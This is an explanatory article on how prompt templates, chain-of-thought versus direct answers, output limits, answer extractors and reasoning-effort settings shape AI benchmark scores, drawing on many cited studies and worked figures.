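# How prompt format affects measured capabilities in AI evaluations

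## What a prompt format is and what a score under one format means

An AI model's score on a test depends on the prompt, the text the tester uses to ask each question. In *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models*, Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues (2024) gave one model the same photographs with different prompts. The model correctly inferred 20.6% of the personal facts they asked about with a plain question and 77.6% with a longer prompt.

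Both figures are accurate counts of right answers. Which one a regulator or software company should quote depends on how the prompt affects the model and what the score is for.

### Models, templates and formats

A language model is a program that continues text. It handles text as tokens, each roughly a short word or part of a longer one, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one token using those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the model produces an end marker or the output reaches a length limit. The rules for picking and stopping are called the sampling settings. The best known is temperature. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, and at higher values it picks less probable ones more often. The photograph study used vision-language models, which accept images as well as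 text.

A benchmark is a collection of questions with known answers, usually hundreds or thousands of them. An evaluator inserts each question into a prompt template, a fixed text with a slot for the question, rather than writing a new prompt each time. *Prompt format* is a broader term for everything an evaluator can vary in the input and the required output except the question's content, including the instructions, the layout, any examples and the form the answer must take.

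A zero-shot prompt contains no solved examples, and a few-shot prompt contains several. A direct-answer prompt asks for the answer without any written reasoning before it, while a chain-of-thought prompt asks the model to write out its reasoning first. The two choices are independent, so a chain-of-thought prompt can be zero-shot or few-shot. Here is one invented question in four formats.

| Format | What the model receives | An output that earns the mark |
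|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, direct answer | A baker fills 3 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 17 rolls. How many are left? Reply with the number only. | 19 |
| Zero-shot, chain of thought | A baker fills 3 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 17 rolls. How many are left? Work step by step, then write the result on a last line after the word "Answer". | 3 × 12 = 36. 36 − 17 = 19. Answer 19 |
| Few-shot, direct answer | 4 rows of 5 jars, 6 broken: 14. 2 boxes of 9 pens, 10 lost: 8. 3 trays of 12 rolls, 17 sold: | 19 |
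| Zero-shot, direct answer, multiple choice | A baker fills 3 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 17 rolls. How many are left? (A) 17 (B) 19 (C) 36 (D) 53. Reply with one letter. | B |

A person who can do the sum would get it right in all four formats, but a language model may not. The formats also have different baseline scores, since random guessing gets about 25% on four-option questions and close to zero on the others.

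Developers train reasoning models to produce a chain of thought before the answer even when the prompt does not ask for one, so the wording of the prompt no longer determines how much the model reasons. That depends in large part on the thinking budget, the amount of reasoning the model may do before answering, which the evaluator sets with a switch, an effort level or a token limit.

Prompting is one part of *elicitation*, the work of getting a model to show what it can do. Elicitation also includes giving the model tools, letting it try a question repeatedly and training it further.

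### The measurement chain

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, a comparison of direct-answer and chain-of-thought prompts, write down the steps between a question and an answer in a notation that fits any format. A question q goes into a template, which gives the prompt I(q). Given that prompt, the model assigns a probability to every possible output, and the software samples one output, y. A small program called the extractor then looks for the answer inside y and returns it as a:

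q → I(q) → y ~ p(y | I(q)) → a = extract(y)

The score is the share of questions for which the extracted answer a matches the reference answer. For the baker's rolls under the chain-of-thought template, y is the whole line of arithmetic and a is the 19 at the end. Under the direct-answer template, y and a are nearly the same, so little extraction is needed.

Only the distribution p comes from the model. The evaluator chooses the template, the sampling settings and the extractor, so a score depends on all four. An experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) shows how much the evaluator's choices can change it. Verma tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems, changing only the limit on output length and keeping the prompts and scoring rule fixed. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens, because every output was cut off, and 93.18%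 with a limit of 1,024. With 256 tokens it scored 51.55%. This score is easier than 0.08% to mistake for a measure of mathematical ability because it looks like an ordinary benchmark result, even though 59.2% of the outputs still hit the limit.

*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) expresses the observed score as a function of the test questions, the prompting protocol, the sampling strategy, the parsing and scoring rule and the model, plus a noise term for things like ambiguous questions and labelling errors. The formula is only a reminder of these factors, because a single score gives one equation with several unknowns, which can't be solved for the model's contribution alone.

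Published evaluations often omit the settings used to test the model. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited academic papers that evaluate language models and found that only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. They argue that a capability claim without its elicitation settings is a claim about one testing configuration.

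### Four routes from format to score

Changing the prompt format can affect how much computation the model does before answering, how well it understands the task, whether it refuses, and whether the scorer can parse its response.

Prompt format affects how much computation a model can do before it answers, because a language model does roughly the same amount for each token. If the prompt asks for only the number, the model has to get from three trays to 19 before it writes anything. If the prompt allows working, the model can write down 36 and use that figure in computing every later token. Sprague and colleagues found that the benefit of written working was large in mathematics and symbolic logic and small almost everywhere else.

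Format can affect a score by changing how well the model understands what the evaluator wants. A model asked where someone took a photograph may answer "in a kitchen" when the evaluator wanted a city. A clearer instruction or two solved examples would fix this without making the model more capable. But the order of the examples can also affect accuracy. Verma put the same five examples in five different orders before 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. It is hard to see why one order would explain the task better than another, so "understanding" describes this effect loosely at best.

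A score also depends on the model's willingness to answer. Developers train models to decline some requests, and a question's wording affects whether a model declines it. Scorers usually mark a refusal as a wrong answer, so a model that refuses half the questions cannot score above 50%, even if it could have answered them all. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) distinguishes abstaining because the model recognises a gap in its own capability from refusing because it is carrying out a safety policy. The two look alike in a table of results, and including policy refusals in a capability score confounds them. Evaluators can at least report the refusal rate, the share of questions the model declines to answer, alongside the accuracy.

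Of the ways a prompt format can affect a score, only the scorer's ability to read the answer does not involve the model's behaviour. In another of Verma's experiments, the model answered the 1,319 mathematics problems once, and three extractors scored the same stored outputs. A rule that took the last number in each response gave 90.37%. A rule that accepted only a number after a set marker gave 87.87%, since some correct responses put the final value elsewhere. A looser rule, which searched for phrases and equals signs typical of a final answer, gave 54.59% because it kept picking up intermediate arithmetic. A prompt that fixes the form of the last line makes answers easier to extract, and some apparent improvements in reasoning under a new prompt may come only from this.

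These routes can also work against one another. When Verma switched on the small model's reasoning mode but kept the output limit at 256 tokens, the extra reasoning used up the limit and left almost no final answers to score, so accuracy was 8.4%.

An accuracy figure alone cannot show which route is at work, but reading the outputs often can. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) joins government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. Its *Best Practice* (2026) recommends reading the transcripts of failed runs in particular and looking for problems that include misread instructions, formatting errors and subtle refusals. These correspond closely to three of the four routes.

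### Three things a score may be meant to estimate

Whether 20.6% or 77.6% is the right figure depends on what the figure is for. NAAIMES and the US draft guidance that NIST announced in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* both put choosing the objective before designing the test. Three objectives matter most for the choice of prompt, and they call for different prompts.

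An evaluator who wants to know how a model performs in ordinary use needs prompts that real users write and the settings of the real product. Refusals should count against the model here, because a user who meets a refusal gets no answer. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that the prompt, the surrounding software and the amount of computation in a benchmark test often differ from those in deployed products. Users also phrase the same request in many ways, so a single realistic prompt is not enough. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024), a study of GPT-4 on simple tasks with definite answers, found that results varied too much across equivalent phrasings to establish whether the model could do a task. An average over a sample of realistic wordings is a better estimate than the result from any one of them.

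When comparing models, NAAIMES would always hold the scoring criteria and graders constant, but would standardise the prompt more or less strictly depending on what the evaluator wants to learn. Identical prompts can make a comparison unfair, because a format can suit one model and handicap another. Verma compared two ways of scoring multiple-choice questions. One extracted the letter from the model's written answer, and the other used the probabilities of the answer letters at the first position of the response. The two results differed by 56 points for Qwen3-14B, 12.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B. A ranking based on the letter probabilities would partly have reflected how well each model suited that method.

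So the comparison has to answer a narrower question than which model is better. A company that will run one fixed prompt in its product should test every candidate model with that prompt. Someone who wants to know which model is more capable should look for a good prompt for each, with similar effort spent on each, though effort is harder to keep equal than wording.

The remaining objective is to estimate the most that a given actor could get from the model, which is usually what matters most for questions of misuse. This requires a threat model, which specifies who might misuse the model and with what access, skill and effort. Tömekçe and colleagues assumed someone who can only query the model and wants a simple method that works at scale. They chose their prompts to avoid understating what such a person could learn, and concluded that asking naive questions severely underestimates the privacy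 risk.

The prompts that suit this purpose are the strongest ones the actor could plausibly find. They may invite reasoning, supply examples or lower the refusal rate, and the actor may also have tools and many attempts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the European Union's code of practice for AI developers as likewise requiring signatories to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art, and to match them to what likely misusers could do and to the setting in which people will use the model. The match matters because a plain question understates what a patient adversary could extract, while an evaluation with further training and a large computing budget overstates what a casual snoop could.

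If an evaluator tries many prompts and reports the best result on the same questions, that score will partly reflect luck as well as the model's skill. NAAIMES therefore asks evaluators to tune prompts on one set of questions and take the final score from another, and calls not doing this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

### Why low and high scores carry different weight

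In the sense that matters for misuse, a model *can* do something if some prompt within the actor's reach gets it to succeed. One working prompt is enough to show this, while a low score only reflects failures under the particular prompts tested. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) states that manual prompting can demonstrate that a capability exists, but that failing to elicit it does not imply the model would lack it under a different prompt.

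A model's score under one prompt can be far below what it can achieve. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) cites work that raised GPT-4's accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, from 53.9% to 84.3% with special prompting and a tool for running code. A reader who had taken 53.9% as GPT-4's limit would have been about 30 points too low. Even 84.3% may not be the limit, since no one can guarantee that a particular prompt is the best one for a task.

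This asymmetry applies to claims about what a model can do. It largely disappears when estimating how well the model does in ordinary use, because a low average over representative prompts is direct evidence that users are getting poor answers, even if a better prompt might have produced better ones.

A low score is also stronger evidence that a model lacks a capability when the evaluator has tried harder to elicit it. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score an evaluator obtained and the score that a stated amount of further effort would obtain. If the score stays low after dozens of varied prompts, several attempts per question and suitable tools, the gap is probably small for an actor with modest resources. It could be almost any size if the evaluator has tried only a single direct-answer prompt. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* proposes automating the search for prompts with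 soft prompts, strings of numbers that an optimiser adjusts in place of words, so that evaluators are less likely to miss a capability.

High scores are much stronger evidence, but other explanations, including chance, must be ruled out first. On 20 four-option questions, a model that guesses blindly has about a one in a thousand chance of getting 12 or more right, so a score of 60% on a single run is hard to attribute to luck. If the evaluator tries 100 prompts and the guesses are independent, the probability that at least one prompt yields 12 or more correct answers rises to about 9%.

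Leaked answers are the harder problem to fix. Language models learn from huge quantities of internet text, and test questions get into that text. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* reports that GPT-4 had a higher success rate on more popular problems from programming and mathematics sites, but only for problems published before its training data ended. Questions written after that date, or never published, are the best protection. A model may also find answers during the test by searching the web or coming across a solution file in the test environment, and NAAIMES advises evaluators to cut off internet access unless the task needs it.

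A high score that survives these checks shows that the model can answer questions of this kind under this format. It does not show whether the questions represent the skill in the benchmark's name. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn that high scores need interpretation. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, give one reason, which is that a task specified precisely enough to test is also specified precisely enough to train for. They also caution that a single success shows that something is feasible but gives little evidence of how often it would work, so they recommend reporting a best-case result together with the success rate for a given budget or number of attempts.

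## Direct answers compared with step-by-step reasoning

A model's score can change by tens of points when it writes out its reasoning before answering. Scores on some arithmetic tests have more than quadrupled, but scores on most general knowledge tests barely change, and on a few tasks they fall sharply. Much of this pattern follows from how language models produce text.

### Why writing out the steps can help

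*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces chain-of-thought prompting with a problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 to make lunch and buys 6 more. Asked how many apples the cafeteria has, the model answered 27 under a direct-answer prompt. Under a chain-of-thought prompt, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and that 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

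In problems like the one about the baker's rolls, a model that answers directly must do every step before it writes anything, while written working splits the problem into easier ones. To continue the text "23 − 20 =", the model needs only one subtraction, on two numbers already in its input. When it reaches "3 + 6 =", it can read the result of the first step, so the text serves as a memory for intermediate results. Writing out the steps also gives longer problems more computation, whereas a direct answer gets the same small amount for two steps as for ten.

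A little probability shows when this should help. Let q be the question, z a piece of written working and a an answer. Under a chain-of-thought prompt, the probability that the model gives answer a is a sum over all the working it might write:

p(a | q) = Σ p(z | q) × p(a | q, z)

Step-by-step reasoning raises accuracy if the model's working usually makes the right answer easy to reach, and lowers it if the working is usually misleading. Errors also build up. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 98% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all ten right about 82% of the time. At 90% per step, this falls to 35%, and a model that answers directly may do better. This fits what Wei and colleagues saw in small models, which wrote fluent but illogical working and scored lower than they did with direct answers. In their tests, the technique helped only models with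 around 100 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

The extra tokens might help for reasons unrelated to their content, and Wei and colleagues tested two such explanations. To test whether more computation was enough, they had models write a row of dots, as long as the equation the problem needed, before answering. To test whether the reasoning steps only helped models recall relevant knowledge, they had models write the steps after the answer. Both variants scored about the same as direct answers on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, so the content of the steps and their position before the answer both seem to matter.

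The result with the dots may not hold for every model and task. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) finds that models answering simple factual questions do use reasoning tokens for computation that doesn't depend on the tokens' meaning. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so both findings can be right.

A prompt that asks for an answer and then an explanation is a direct-answer prompt, however much reasoning the output contains, because the reasoning comes after the answer. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) describes a Llama model that received a mathematics problem with no instructions. The model wrote a wrong final answer first, reached the correct intermediate result in its explanation, and then reaffirmed the wrong answer.

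### The first chain-of-thought results

Wei and colleagues wrote eight example problems with worked solutions by hand and placed them before each test question as a few-shot prompt. With this prompt, the score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, rose from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K. Gains on single-step problems were very small or negative, as the cafeteria example would suggest, because these problems have no intermediate result to store. The researchers also read some of the working from another model. Of 50 outputs with a correct final answer, 48 had sound reasoning. Of 50 with a wrong answer, 23 were almost correct apart from a slip such as a calculation error or a missing step.

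A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, got much of the same effect without any examples by adding the phrase "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. The phrase raised the accuracy of an OpenAI model of the time from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%.

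One result from Kojima and colleagues shows that such gains can depend on how the final answer is requested. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer, such as whether a pear would sink in water. The added phrase seemed to raise accuracy on it from 12.7% to 54.8%. But blind guessing gets about half of yes-or-no questions right, so poor reasoning alone can't explain the 12.7%. When they requested the final answer with the generic words "The answer is", instead of a phrase fitted to the answer format, direct answers scored 54.3% and step-by-step answers 52.3%, so the 42-point gain became a 2-point loss. The same change on MultiArith left a gain of nearly 57 points, so there the benefit of reasoning was real.

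### Which tasks gain

Sprague and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompts improve scores mainly on symbolic, mathematical and logical tasks, although by 2024 many researchers expected them to help with almost any task that involves reasoning. They searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompts with direct-answer prompts, for a total of 1,218 comparisons. Chain-of-thought prompts raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, which a short program could solve, such as sorting words or tracking a coin through a series of flips. The average gain was 12.3 points in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with chain-of-thought prompts and 56.1 without them.

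Some tests outside those three categories also showed large gains, but several of them contained hidden logic or arithmetic. A navigation task in BIG-Bench Hard depends on counting steps. The moral scenarios questions in MMLU, the test of academic subjects, each ask two independent questions, and the model has to combine its answers into one option. A benchmark's name is therefore a poor guide to whether written reasoning will help.

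Published comparisons use different models, prompts and scoring rules, and researchers choose which tasks to report, so Sprague and colleagues also ran their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. Step-by-step reasoning raised scores by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 points on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, but made little or no difference on tests of commonsense, language understanding and reading comprehension.

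Across 13 datasets of knowledge, commonsense and informal reasoning, 59 of the comparisons between a model's direct and step-by-step scores, about 32%, still showed a statistically significant gain from step-by-step reasoning, even with a very strict threshold to allow for the number of tests. Of these gains, 26 were on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU Pro. Ten of the 14 models improved on StrategyQA, and six improved on MuSR, which includes murder mysteries to be solved from clues.

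To find out why chain-of-thought prompting raised scores at all on MMLU, a knowledge test, Sprague and colleagues split the items by whether the question or the model's output contained an equals sign. Items with one accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain. On the others, direct-answer and chain-of-thought prompts gave almost identical accuracy. The split shows convincingly where the gain came from, but an evaluator could not use it to decide in advance which questions need a chain-of-thought prompt, because it depends partly on the model's output.

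Another experiment separated planning from execution. The model first turned each problem into a formal plan, which for mathematics was a short Python program. Then either the model answered directly from the plan, the model worked through the plan step by step, or ordinary software ran the plan. On many of the datasets, having a plan accounted for only a small part of the gain and working through the steps accounted for most of it, as expected if written text mainly stores intermediate results. Running the plan as software scored higher than either of the other methods in most settings, so even a good chain-of-thought score can understate what a model would achieve with a calculator or a code interpreter.

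Sprague and colleagues do not treat the 0.7-point difference outside mathematics, symbols and logic as an advantage for written reasoning, because the two prompts use unequal amounts of computation. They argue that a fair comparison would equalize computation, for example by combining the direct answers from several prompts. In a worked example from *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026), the direct answer to a mathematics question took 12 tokens and the chain of thought took 218. About 18 direct answers could be generated with the same number of output tokens and combined by a vote.

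The matched comparison is necessary for deciding how to allocate computing resources, but not for estimating what a misuser could get from a model, since the misuser can let the model write 218 tokens.

### Direct prompts that do not yield direct answers

Another weakness of the comparison is that a model may write out its reasoning even when the prompt tells it not to. The direct-answer score then includes part of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning. This problem has grown as models have improved. Of the 20 published comparisons that Ariel and colleagues examined, 16 had no safeguard against this. Sprague and colleagues guarded against it by tracking how early in the output the answer appeared.

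Ariel and colleagues measured the effect using two kinds of direct answer. For a *requested* answer, they asked the model for the final answer without any working. For a *forced* answer, they wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and cut the model off after at most 16 more tokens. They tested 29 open-weight models with 24 prompt templates.

On GSM8K, 43% of the requested answers ran past 16 tokens, and a language model judge found a reasoning step in 63% of those long answers. The extra text improved accuracy on MATH-500, a selection of competition problems. Long requested answers there were correct 38.0% of the time. On the same questions, the models scored 17.7% when the researchers forced a direct answer and 46.9% with a chain-of-thought prompt. A stricter instruction, which forbade showing any working "under any circumstances", still produced long answers a third of the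 time.

The most accurate model in the study, the commercial Qwen4-Max with its built-in reasoning switched off, shows how much this can distort a result. Chain-of-thought prompting raised its score on MATH-500 by 2.7 points over requested answers and by 16.0 points over forced ones. A simple correction accounts for most of the difference. Let w be the share of requested answers that run long, and suppose that long answers score like chain-of-thought answers and short ones like forced answers. Then

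gain over requested answers ≈ (1 − w) × gain over forced answers

For Qwen4-Max, w was 79%, which gives 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points. A reader who saw only the 2.7 might conclude that the model does mathematics nearly as well without reasoning, when it had been reasoning all along.

Models differ in how often they reason without being asked, so the choice of baseline also changes which of them appear to benefit most. Switching from requested to forced direct answers reversed the order of about one in five pairs of models. Adding five example questions with bare answers to the prompt lowered average GSM8K accuracy by 5.67 points when direct answers were requested, but raised it by 2.87 points when they were forced. The likely reason is that the examples nearly stopped the models from reasoning unasked, cutting the share of long answers from 43.7% to 4.0%.

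Forcing a direct answer by starting the model's reply and cutting it short can change how the model answers in other ways, so forced answers are not necessarily the correct baseline. But an evaluator who reports a direct-answer score can easily count how many outputs were long, and the score is hard to interpret without that count.

### Tasks where written reasoning lowers accuracy

People sometimes do worse when they think aloud. For instance, witnesses who describe a face can become worse at recognising it. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested models on six tasks of this kind from psychology, with and without chain-of-thought prompts. The prompts made performance much worse on three of the tasks.

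In the first task, a model saw 15 strings of letters generated by a hidden set of rules and had to judge whether a new string followed the same rules. The study used 4,400 problems, and guessing gets half of them right. In the face task, a model saw one face and had to pick the same person from five candidates who all fitted the same verbal description. In the vehicle task, a model had to learn labels for ten vehicles over repeated passes, with feedback after each guess. One feature predicted the label 80% of the time, while the licence plate identified each vehicle exactly. The table gives the result for direct answers first, then for chain of thought.

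| Model | Letter strings, accuracy | Faces, accuracy | Vehicles, passes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% → 64.4% | 64.0% → 51.2% | 2.9 → 12.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% → 62.7% | 44.0% → 29.6% | 2.4 → 5.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% → 67.7% | 97.8% → 94.8% | 2.3 → 6.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% → 62.0% | 66.0% → 54.6% | not tested |

The largest loss that Liu and colleagues report, 36.3 points on the letter strings, is less secure than these. It compares OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before every answer, with direct answers from GPT-4o, because the researchers could not switch off o1-preview's reasoning. The two models differ in other ways, so the 23.1-point drop when GPT-4o itself reasoned step by step instead of answering directly is better evidence.

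Step-by-step reasoning can lower accuracy, as the vehicle task shows. GPT-4o labelled every vehicle correctly by the second or third pass when it answered directly, but with chain of thought it still got only eight of ten right after 15 passes, exactly the share that follows the general rule. The correct labels were all in its input, but its written reasoning probably steered it towards the rule and away from the plates. When the researchers told it firmly to match licence plates, the loss in accuracy disappeared. The result therefore applies to one way of reasoning about the task, and a different chain-of-thought prompt can change it.

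Results on the remaining three tasks were mixed. Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's score for spotting logical contradictions from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set of sentences, but lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 73.2% to 68.2%. Scores on a task about tilting cups of water did not change significantly. Scores for choosing the best of four apartments from a long list of features mostly improved, but Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 42% to 6% on the hardest version. That model often failed to return any answer after reasoning, so its low score is a poor measure of its judgement.

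Because Liu and colleagues picked tasks where they expected losses, their study can't show how common such losses are. It does suggest that they are unusual, since none of the 100,000 random samples they drew from 378 of Sprague and colleagues' comparisons had an average loss as large as the one in Liu and colleagues' tasks.

Written reasoning can also cause smaller losses on a benchmark where it helps on average. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked models 198 difficult science questions 25 times each. Asking for step-by-step reasoning generally raised average accuracy in models without built-in reasoning, by 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro answered correctly in all 25 runs fell by 17.2 points, because reasoning introduced occasional errors on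 questions the model otherwise always got right. An evaluator who asks each question only once would not see this inconsistency, which matters a good deal to anyone who needs the right answer every time.

### A ranking that reversed

Google's technical report *Gemini* (2023) compares Gemini Ultra, the largest of the models Google announced that December, with OpenAI's GPT-4 on MMLU. GPT-4 scored higher with five solved examples in the prompt, but Gemini Ultra scored higher with 32 sampled chains of thought per question. Gemini Ultra's score with the second method was 90.04%, above the 89.8% that the benchmark's creators give for human experts. The report's appendix adds two more comparisons.

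| Format | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| Single most probable answer, no chain of thought | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| 32 chains of thought alone | 85.0% | about 87.3% |
| 32 chains of thought, with a direct answer as fallback | 90.04% | 87.29% |

GPT-4 leads in three of the four rows, including the one that uses the 32 chains of thought alone. Gemini Ultra leads only when a selection rule is added. Under this rule, the software returned the chains' answer if enough of the 32 agreed on it, and otherwise returned the model's direct answer. Google tuned the required level of agreement separately for each model, on questions set aside for the purpose. The rule added about 5 points to Gemini Ultra's score and almost nothing to GPT-4's.

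Written reasoning changed whether Gemini Ultra was right on at least one question in nine, although its average scores were close, at 84.0% for direct answers and 85.0% for the chains alone. The rule always returns either the majority answer from the chains or the direct answer, so it can be right only where at least one of them is. For it to reach 90%, direct answers must have been right and the chains wrong on at least 5% of all questions, and the chains must have been right and direct answers wrong on at least 6%.

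A headline based on either row would be honest. On these numbers, customers had a reason to prefer Gemini Ultra if they were willing to pay for 32 reasoning chains per question and tune the selection rule, but not if they planned to ask each question once without step-by-step reasoning.

### What to expect from each kind of task

Evaluators should expect a chain-of-thought prompt to raise scores substantially on mathematics, logic and other problems that take several exact steps, and to change scores very little on one-step problems. If a multi-step task shows no large gain, they should first check whether the model was already reasoning under the direct prompt, then whether its direct score was already too high to rise much.

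Recent work finds some benefit from reasoning on simple factual questions, even though they have no steps to work through and older results suggest no benefit. *Thinking to Recall* reports that switching on reasoning let models recall facts they otherwise practically could not, partly because writing down related facts made the right one easier to find. Adding a step-by-step instruction to the prompt brings only a modest gain in models that already reason. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that it raised one such model's recall by 1.1 and 1.3 points on two sets of trivia and search questions. The same instruction lowered accuracy on MATH in three models.

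Step-by-step reasoning can help or hurt on commonsense and social questions. In *BrainBench* (2026), extended reasoning helped models see what a speaker meant beyond the literal words, but hurt on trick questions and simple physics, where models sometimes replaced a correct first answer with a wrong one. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) links longer reasoning to failure on questions about what other people believe. Limiting the number of reasoning tokens reduced the problem, which suggests that the length itself causes some of the failures, even if harder questions also lead to longer reasoning. Reasoning is most likely to hurt performance where the relevant information is hard to put into words, as with faces, or where a simple rule has exceptions.

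Many realistic tasks mix recall with inference. To say whether Mozart died before Napoleon became emperor, a model has to retrieve two dates and compare them. Similarly, to work out where someone took a photograph, it has to recognise details and combine them. Written reasoning should help with the comparison and may also help with retrieval. But if the model writes down a wrong date, the rest of its reasoning builds on that date and is likely to reach the wrong answer.

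It can also be hard to tell whether a model is recalling a fact or inferring it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) gives the example of a question about the band Oasis whose answer is the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. A model might have stored that fact but need some reasoning to retrieve it, or it might never have stored it and instead infer it from knowing that Oasis formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk hosted new bands there. The written steps could look much the same in both cases.

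The evidence on such mixed tasks does not reliably predict whether step-by-step reasoning will help. It improved StrategyQA scores for most of the models Sprague and colleagues tested, but they found no overall gain on MuSiQue, whose questions also chain several facts together. Ariel and colleagues found a median gain of 0.7 points on HotpotQA, which asks models to combine facts from several Wikipedia passages. Evaluators therefore have to run both formats, and should compare the answers question by question as well as on average. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right under both prompts, 15 more only with a direct answer and 18 more only with written reasoning. The two scores, 55% and 58%, are nearly the same, but the model answers 73 questions correctly under at least one prompt. Someone trying to misuse the model could not get all 73 right just by running both prompts, because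 they would still need a way to tell which answer to trust when the two disagree. Google's selection rule shows that agreement among repeated samples can sometimes provide one.

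## Models that reason before they answer

An ordinary language model that follows an instruction to reply with one letter cannot write out its reasoning first. A reasoning model can follow the same instruction and still write thousands of tokens in its chain of thought, which providers often hide or summarise, because the instruction limits only the reply that the user sees. A one-letter reply from a reasoning model is therefore not evidence that it answered without reasoning.

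In the notation for the measurement chain, the software now samples a piece of reasoning r before the reply y, and the extractor reads only y:

q → I(q) → r ~ p(r | I(q), b) → y ~ p(y | I(q), r) → a = extract(y)

A prompt that asks for only a letter shortens the model's answer (y) but may not change the reasoning that comes before it (r). To compare direct answers with step-by-step reasoning in a model like this, the evaluator has to change the thinking budget (b).

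### Switches, effort levels and token limits

The table shows how an evaluator can set b in eight current models, according to Anthropic's *Effort*, Google Cloud's *Thinking* and OpenAI's developer documentation.

| Model | Control | Default | Can reasoning be off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Five effort levels, low to max | High | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Five effort levels, low to max | Medium | No |
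| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Five effort levels and a switch | Medium | Yes, at high effort or below |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Effort levels from low upwards | Medium | No |
| GPT-5.6 | Effort levels, none to max | Medium | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low, medium, high | High | No |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Minimal, low, medium, high | Minimal | Nearly, at minimal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Token budget up to 24,576 | Automatic, up to 8,192 | Yes, with a budget of 0 |

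A growing number of the strongest models don't let evaluators turn reasoning off. GPT-5.6 accepts a reasoning effort of "none", but GPT-6.2 Astra rejects it. Ariel and colleagues point out that evaluators can get a direct answer from such models only by asking for one or by writing the start of the reply. Claude Fable 5.2 rules out the second method too, because its interface rejects requests that begin the model's reply. Asking is unreliable. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, a line such as "answer directly without deliberating" usually kept Claude Fable 5.1 from thinking, but did not stop Fable 5.2 at medium effort or above. An evaluator who gave both versions the same prompt with that line could therefore be comparing Fable 5.1 without reasoning to Fable 5.2 with it, and credit the difference to the newer model's ability.

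Effort levels are also a poor measure of how much a model thinks. Anthropic describes effort as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and a model at a given level thinks longer about harder problems. The same level produces different amounts of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5. Claude Opus 5 defaults to high effort and Opus 5.5 to medium, so a test script that doesn't set effort runs the newer model one level lower.

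Companies that resell access to models add further differences. For Gemini 3 models, Vercel's gateway, which passes requests to several providers, keeps "low" as low but changes every other shared effort level to high, so a request for medium effort runs at high. For the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, Doubleword's *Reasoning effort* lists "none" as a supported level, while Tinfoil, another hosting company, says the model always reasons. Tinfoil also accepts an effort level for Llama 3.3 70B without returning an error, although that model has no reasoning mode. In some Qwen models, a short command in the prompt turns reasoning on or off, so an evaluator who edits the template can change the setting by accident.

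Evaluators also need to set the output limit carefully, because reasoning tokens usually count towards it and can use it up, as they did in Verma's test with a 256-token limit. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when starting out with its models, but many older test scripts allow only a few hundred.

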